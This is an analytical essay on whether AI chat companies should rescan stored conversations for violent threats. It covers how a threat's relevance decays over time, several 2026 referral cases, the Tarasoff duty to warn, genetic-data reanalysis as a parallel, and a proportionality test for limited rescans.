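Suppose 1,000 users each write that they will kill someone this weekend. Ten try that weekend, and one more tries during the following year. On Friday the risk from each user is about one in 90, but by Monday it is one in 990 for those who did nothing. Suppose another 1,000 users write that they hate a former boss and want him dead, without giving a date, and ten of them attack at a steady rate over two years. After one year, five of the remaining 995 will still attack, or about one in 200. In these invented figures, the risk falls by a factor of eleven in three days after a dated threat but takes a year to halve after an undated grievance.

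| What the user wrote | Found after a week | Found after a year | Most intrusive response that usually makes sense after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat to kill someone on a particular Saturday | Urgent if the Saturday is still ahead | Weak evidence unless the user repeated it | Improving the detector |
| A standing grievance against a former boss | Worth a closer look | Still worth a look if the user has returned to the subject | Restricting the account, or a warning if recent messages are worse |
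| A question about buying a rifle quickly | Possibly a sign of preparation | Almost no evidence by itself | Improving the detector |
| A confession to setting fire to a garage | Police can investigate | Police may still be able to investigate | A referral, if the crime was serious |

An old confession to arson keeps its value because the passage of time doesn't change whether the fire happened. Reporting it may help solve a crime, but it won't prevent one unless the user seems likely to set another fire.

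A threat can also become relevant again if it concerns an event that recurs every year. If someone wrote last year about attacking the October fair, a reviewer may need to consider that message again this September. In every row, newer messages matter more than the old one, so a reviewer who finds a serious match should check what the user has written since. Anthropic's security staff do something similar with threats against the company. The American Prospect quotes Anthropic saying it tracks "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. This suits cases where someone has an ongoing grievance, but it also means keeping a list of people who may never do anything.

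### Arrests after recent chats

None of the referrals that led to arrests in 2026 appears to have come from a rescan. The best documented referral involved a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. He wrote to ChatGPT about his former girlfriend, "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026). He described waiting for her with flowers outside her gym and shooting her, then himself, if she refused to take him back. OpenAI's reviewers read the flagged conversations and the company told the FBI, which passed them to the local sheriff's office about six days before his arrest on 29 May. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) reports that detectives compared the chats with texts he had sent her and found the threat credible. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking, and received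 eight years' probation.

The Korean article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) dates the threat to March. If that is right, the man's deadline had passed about two months before the arrest. The danger remained, because he kept contacting her from temporary phone numbers after she blocked him. He also told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns.

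Anthropic's Florida case moved faster. On 26 September, the woman who called Claude her diary wrote about attacking the sheriff's office, the next day she mentioned a new gun, and on 30 September prosecutors charged her (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). The account of how Anthropic handled her messages comes from the arrest report, and the company hasn't confirmed it (Tech Times UK, 2026, *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?*). Hers is at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*).

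In another case, a user told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. The man told a newspaper he had been joking, and police hadn't arrested or charged him by 4 September. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic didn't give officers the chats themselves, so they couldn't judge how serious he sounded.

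These arrests show what police can check when a chat is recent, though they don't show that the users would have attacked anyone. In the analyst's case, police had his texts and could speak to his former girlfriend. If a rescan had found his conversation a year later, some of that evidence might have been gone, but the girlfriend could still have said whether he had left her alone. An old match that names a victim is therefore easier to check than one that threatens a crowd.

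### Whether the duty to warn fits a chatbot company

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he meant to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October. Her parents sued, and the resulting *Tarasoff* ruling held that therapists have a duty to protect an intended victim when they recognise a serious danger, or should recognise it by the standards of their profession. Depending on the case, that can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

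Poddar acted on his threat about two months after making it, and he had tied it to a future event. The case also shows that calling the police may not be enough.

US law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the therapist's special relationship with the patient. A therapist can question and treat a patient, and sometimes start the process of committing them to hospital, while a chatbot company can do little more than close an account. But the company may hold more of a user's words than any therapist hears, and its chatbot may have answered the user's questions about how to carry out the attack. A court might find that the company had a duty because its chatbot made an attack more likely, without comparing the company to a therapist.

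Even therapists' duties have limits. A county released a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. In 1980 the same court held that the county had no duty to warn, because the boy had named no identifiable victim. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Under that rule, a therapist would have a duty to protect the analyst's former girlfriend, but not the thousands of people at the October fair. In 2016 Washington's supreme court extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom a patient hadn't named.

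The part of *Tarasoff* about what a therapist should have recognised is hard to apply to a chat archive. Psychotherapy has professional standards, but nobody has agreed on what a competent chatbot company should notice. If courts applied that part to stored chats, every new detector could expand what a company should have known. The part about danger a therapist has actually recognised is easier to apply. Once a reviewer has concluded that a particular person is in serious danger, the company should take reasonable steps to protect that person, whether the chat is a day or a year old.

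A duty to warn can also backfire. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across US states and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have confided less, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One comparison of states can't rule out other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings always save lives.

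### What genetic laboratories do when knowledge changes

Medicine has a closer model for duties that arise from new knowledge. A laboratory may sequence the DNA of a child with an unexplained illness and find no cause. If researchers link a gene to that illness two years later, the laboratory still has the data, and a second analysis might find the cause.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues combined 29 studies of undiagnosed patients and found that reanalysing their genetic data produced a diagnosis for about 10% of them. In 2025 the European project Solve-RD reported that systematic reanalysis had found the cause of disease in 506 of 6,004 families (8.4%). Of the 552 disease-causing variants it identified, 464 were found through new knowledge, such as recently discovered disease genes and variants that experts had reclassified, and only 88 required specialised new analysis methods.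 Similarly, a chat company that rescans only when its software improves could miss threats that new knowledge about how attackers prepare would help it find.

Genetics societies have been cautious about making recontact a duty. The European Society of Human Genetics considers recontacting patients desirable where possible if the new information matters to their health, but says this should fit the consent they gave and the resources available. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics treats recontact as a shared responsibility of laboratories, doctors and patients. For research participants, the American Society of Human Genetics recommends trying to recontact people when a new interpretation is likely to affect their care. It limits this responsibility to while the project is funded, and doesn't expect researchers to keep searching the literature for changes.

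So in medicine, the obligation to share an important finding is stronger than the obligation to look for one, even though about one search in ten succeeds and most patients want the answer. A general duty to rescan chats is hard to justify, because only one chat in ten million was dangerous in the earlier example of a billion chats, and the finding would be an accusation. These reasons don't excuse a company from acting on a serious match it already has.

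### Wider referral or more transparency

People who favour earlier and wider referral, including British Columbia's premier and the families suing OpenAI, can cite the case of the Florida analyst. OpenAI knew what he told ChatGPT but not what he was texting his former girlfriend, while the police could compare the two. A company that waits until it is nearly certain may be waiting for evidence that only the police can get. A needless police visit is also a much smaller harm than eight deaths.

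Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better than only banning it. But he would judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. He wants companies to publish their standards and, if those prove too strict, governments to develop uniform ones. He also warns that a reporting standard for chatbots would presumably spread to texts, email and documents stored online. Bill C-34 doesn't go that far. It would exclude private messaging, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. Neilson predicts in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies would still err on the side of caution at their users' expense.

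The two sides disagree partly about how many harmless people the police would visit for each attack they prevented, and nobody knows that number. For old matches, Geist's position is more convincing, because most old threats have lost much of their value as warnings and wider referral would mainly add visits to people who did nothing. It is less convincing when the matched conversation names someone who may still be in danger, such as the analyst's former girlfriend, because publishing a yearly total doesn't help her.

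### A limited rescan

Courts in Europe and Canada apply a test called *proportionality* to measures that interfere with people's rights. A measure must be suitable (it can achieve its aim), necessary (no milder measure would work about as well), and balanced (its benefit justifies its harm). A company can apply the same test to a rescan by adopting nine limits.

| Limit | What the company does | How the limit makes the rescan proportionate |
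|---|---|---|
| A named threat | Describes the planned harm it is looking for | Suitable: staff can test whether the detector finds that harm |
| A written trigger | Records what new tool or knowledge justifies the search, and who approved it | Necessary: a routine upgrade isn't enough |
| A date range | Scans only chats from the period when the threat could have arisen and could still matter | Necessary: older chats stay closed |
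| A trial on a sample | Runs the detector on a million random chats | Balanced: staff learn the number of false alarms before the full scan |
| Statistics before identities | Counts and groups the flags without names | Necessary: totals may be all the company needs |
| Blind human review | Has two people read each remaining chat without the user's name | Balanced: fewer people learn who wrote it |
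| Deletion of non-matches | Deletes new scores and copies, and cancels flags that reviewers dismiss | Balanced: harmless users suffer no lasting effect |
| Appeal | Lets users challenge a restriction before someone new | Balanced: the company can correct its mistakes |
| Published counts | Reports what the scan found and what staff did | Balanced: outsiders can check the costs against the benefits |

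The trial measures the harm of a rescan better than its benefit, because a million random chats may well include no dangerous ones. The company therefore still needs planted test conversations. It should also write down beforehand how many false alarms would make it stop, since a team that has spent months on a detector will be tempted to accept whatever the trial shows.

Reviewers need to know when the user wrote the conversation, because its age changes what it means. Someone else should look up the user's name and read newer messages only if both reviewers think the danger is serious and current. Re-reviewing past cases with the outcomes hidden can show beforehand how often reviewers are right.

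Deletion has to include the flag, because Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years. A rescan that flags a harmless conversation could therefore keep it in storage long after the user deletes it.

An appeal is harder when the chat is old. Google refused to restore the account of a father who photographed his son for a doctor, even after the police cleared him. A company should accept outside evidence such as a police clearance, and shouldn't hold it against users if they can no longer prove why they wrote something two years ago. It could delay telling a user about a restriction if immediate notice would endanger someone.

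If the company does call the police, it should give them the relevant words, the date and enough of the surrounding conversation to show the context. It should also tell them what it doesn't know, including whether the user has written anything similar since.

The published counts should cover chats scanned, flags, conversations that people read, restrictions, warnings and referrals, along with the age of each match and any known outcome. Anthropic already reports twice a year on government requests for data, so reporting regularly on its own referrals would be a modest addition. Brinsa complains that nobody outside Anthropic can see who decides to call the police, how fast, or at what threshold. Counts alone wouldn't answer that, so the company would also have to publish its rule for calling them.

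### Statistics without names

In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, a tool for studying how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. Software groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers see only descriptions and totals for the rest.

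Anthropic gave results from three studies to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They couldn't, although they did link one group to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that the published results protect privacy. It doesn't cover Anthropic's internal use of the tool, and a language model still reads every conversation in the sample.

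The tool can't find an individual dangerous person. Each of the three studies used about 250,000 conversations. If 100 in a billion conversations were dangerous, a sample that size would have about a one in 40 chance of containing even one. The tool would then drop that conversation, because it removes small groups to protect privacy.

It can't reliably measure how common a danger is. Its instructions favour clear descriptions of harm, so it tends to make conversations sound worse than they are. If a researcher asks what is wrong with each conversation and gives Claude no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong with all of them. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups.

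Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, then grouping the results to understand them. In a rescan, the company could likewise count the flags first, then have the tool describe them in groups. If the largest group were crime fiction, engineers could improve the detector before any reviewer opened a chat.

### One severe threat and one vague one

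Suppose police arrest members of a group in September for trying to make a toxin. They discover that the group had been asking chatbots about an unusual production method since March, and that some members are still free. A chatbot company has no detector for that method, so it builds one. The arrests trigger a rescan, the method defines the threat to look for, and the date range is March to September. This limits the rescan to 250 million of the billion chats from the past two years.

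In a trial on a million chats, the detector raises nine false alarms, about the rate at which Anthropic's biology scan flagged its contractors' exchanges. The full scan would raise about 2,250 false alarms, which reviewers could read in roughly 190 hours. The matches would also lose relevance slowly, because someone who asked about the method in March might still be trying to make it work. The full scan could prevent many deaths, and a narrower search might miss the rest of the group. The full scan passes all three parts of the test, and a confirmed match would probably justify both a restriction and a referral.

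Suppose that after a shooting, a minister asks the same company to find users who "might become violent". The company can't say what a correct match would look like, so it can't measure whether a detector works. With no starting date, the scan would cover all billion chats. If the detector flagged one harmless chat in 1,000, the trial would produce 1,000 false alarms and the full scan about a million. Reviewers would disagree about many of them because nobody had defined what they were looking for.

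Even the correct matches would mostly be angry messages that mention no date, and after a year those would seldom justify more than improving the detector. The company would have opened a million conversations without being able to do much for anyone. It should refuse the full scan and either offer the minister statistics or ask for a specific threat. The answer is different in the toxin case because the company knows what to look for and when, and it can still act on what it finds. Severity alone doesn't explain the difference, since a violent attack could be just as deadly as the toxin.

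A rescan for plans to attack crowds falls between the two, and it could pass if the trial produced few enough false alarms. It might then flag the man who asked about his town's fair. The fair is four weeks away, so his chat is still relevant, but it contains no threat. Two reviewers could reasonably ask to see his newer messages. If those show no sign of a plan, the company should cancel the flag and leave his account alone.
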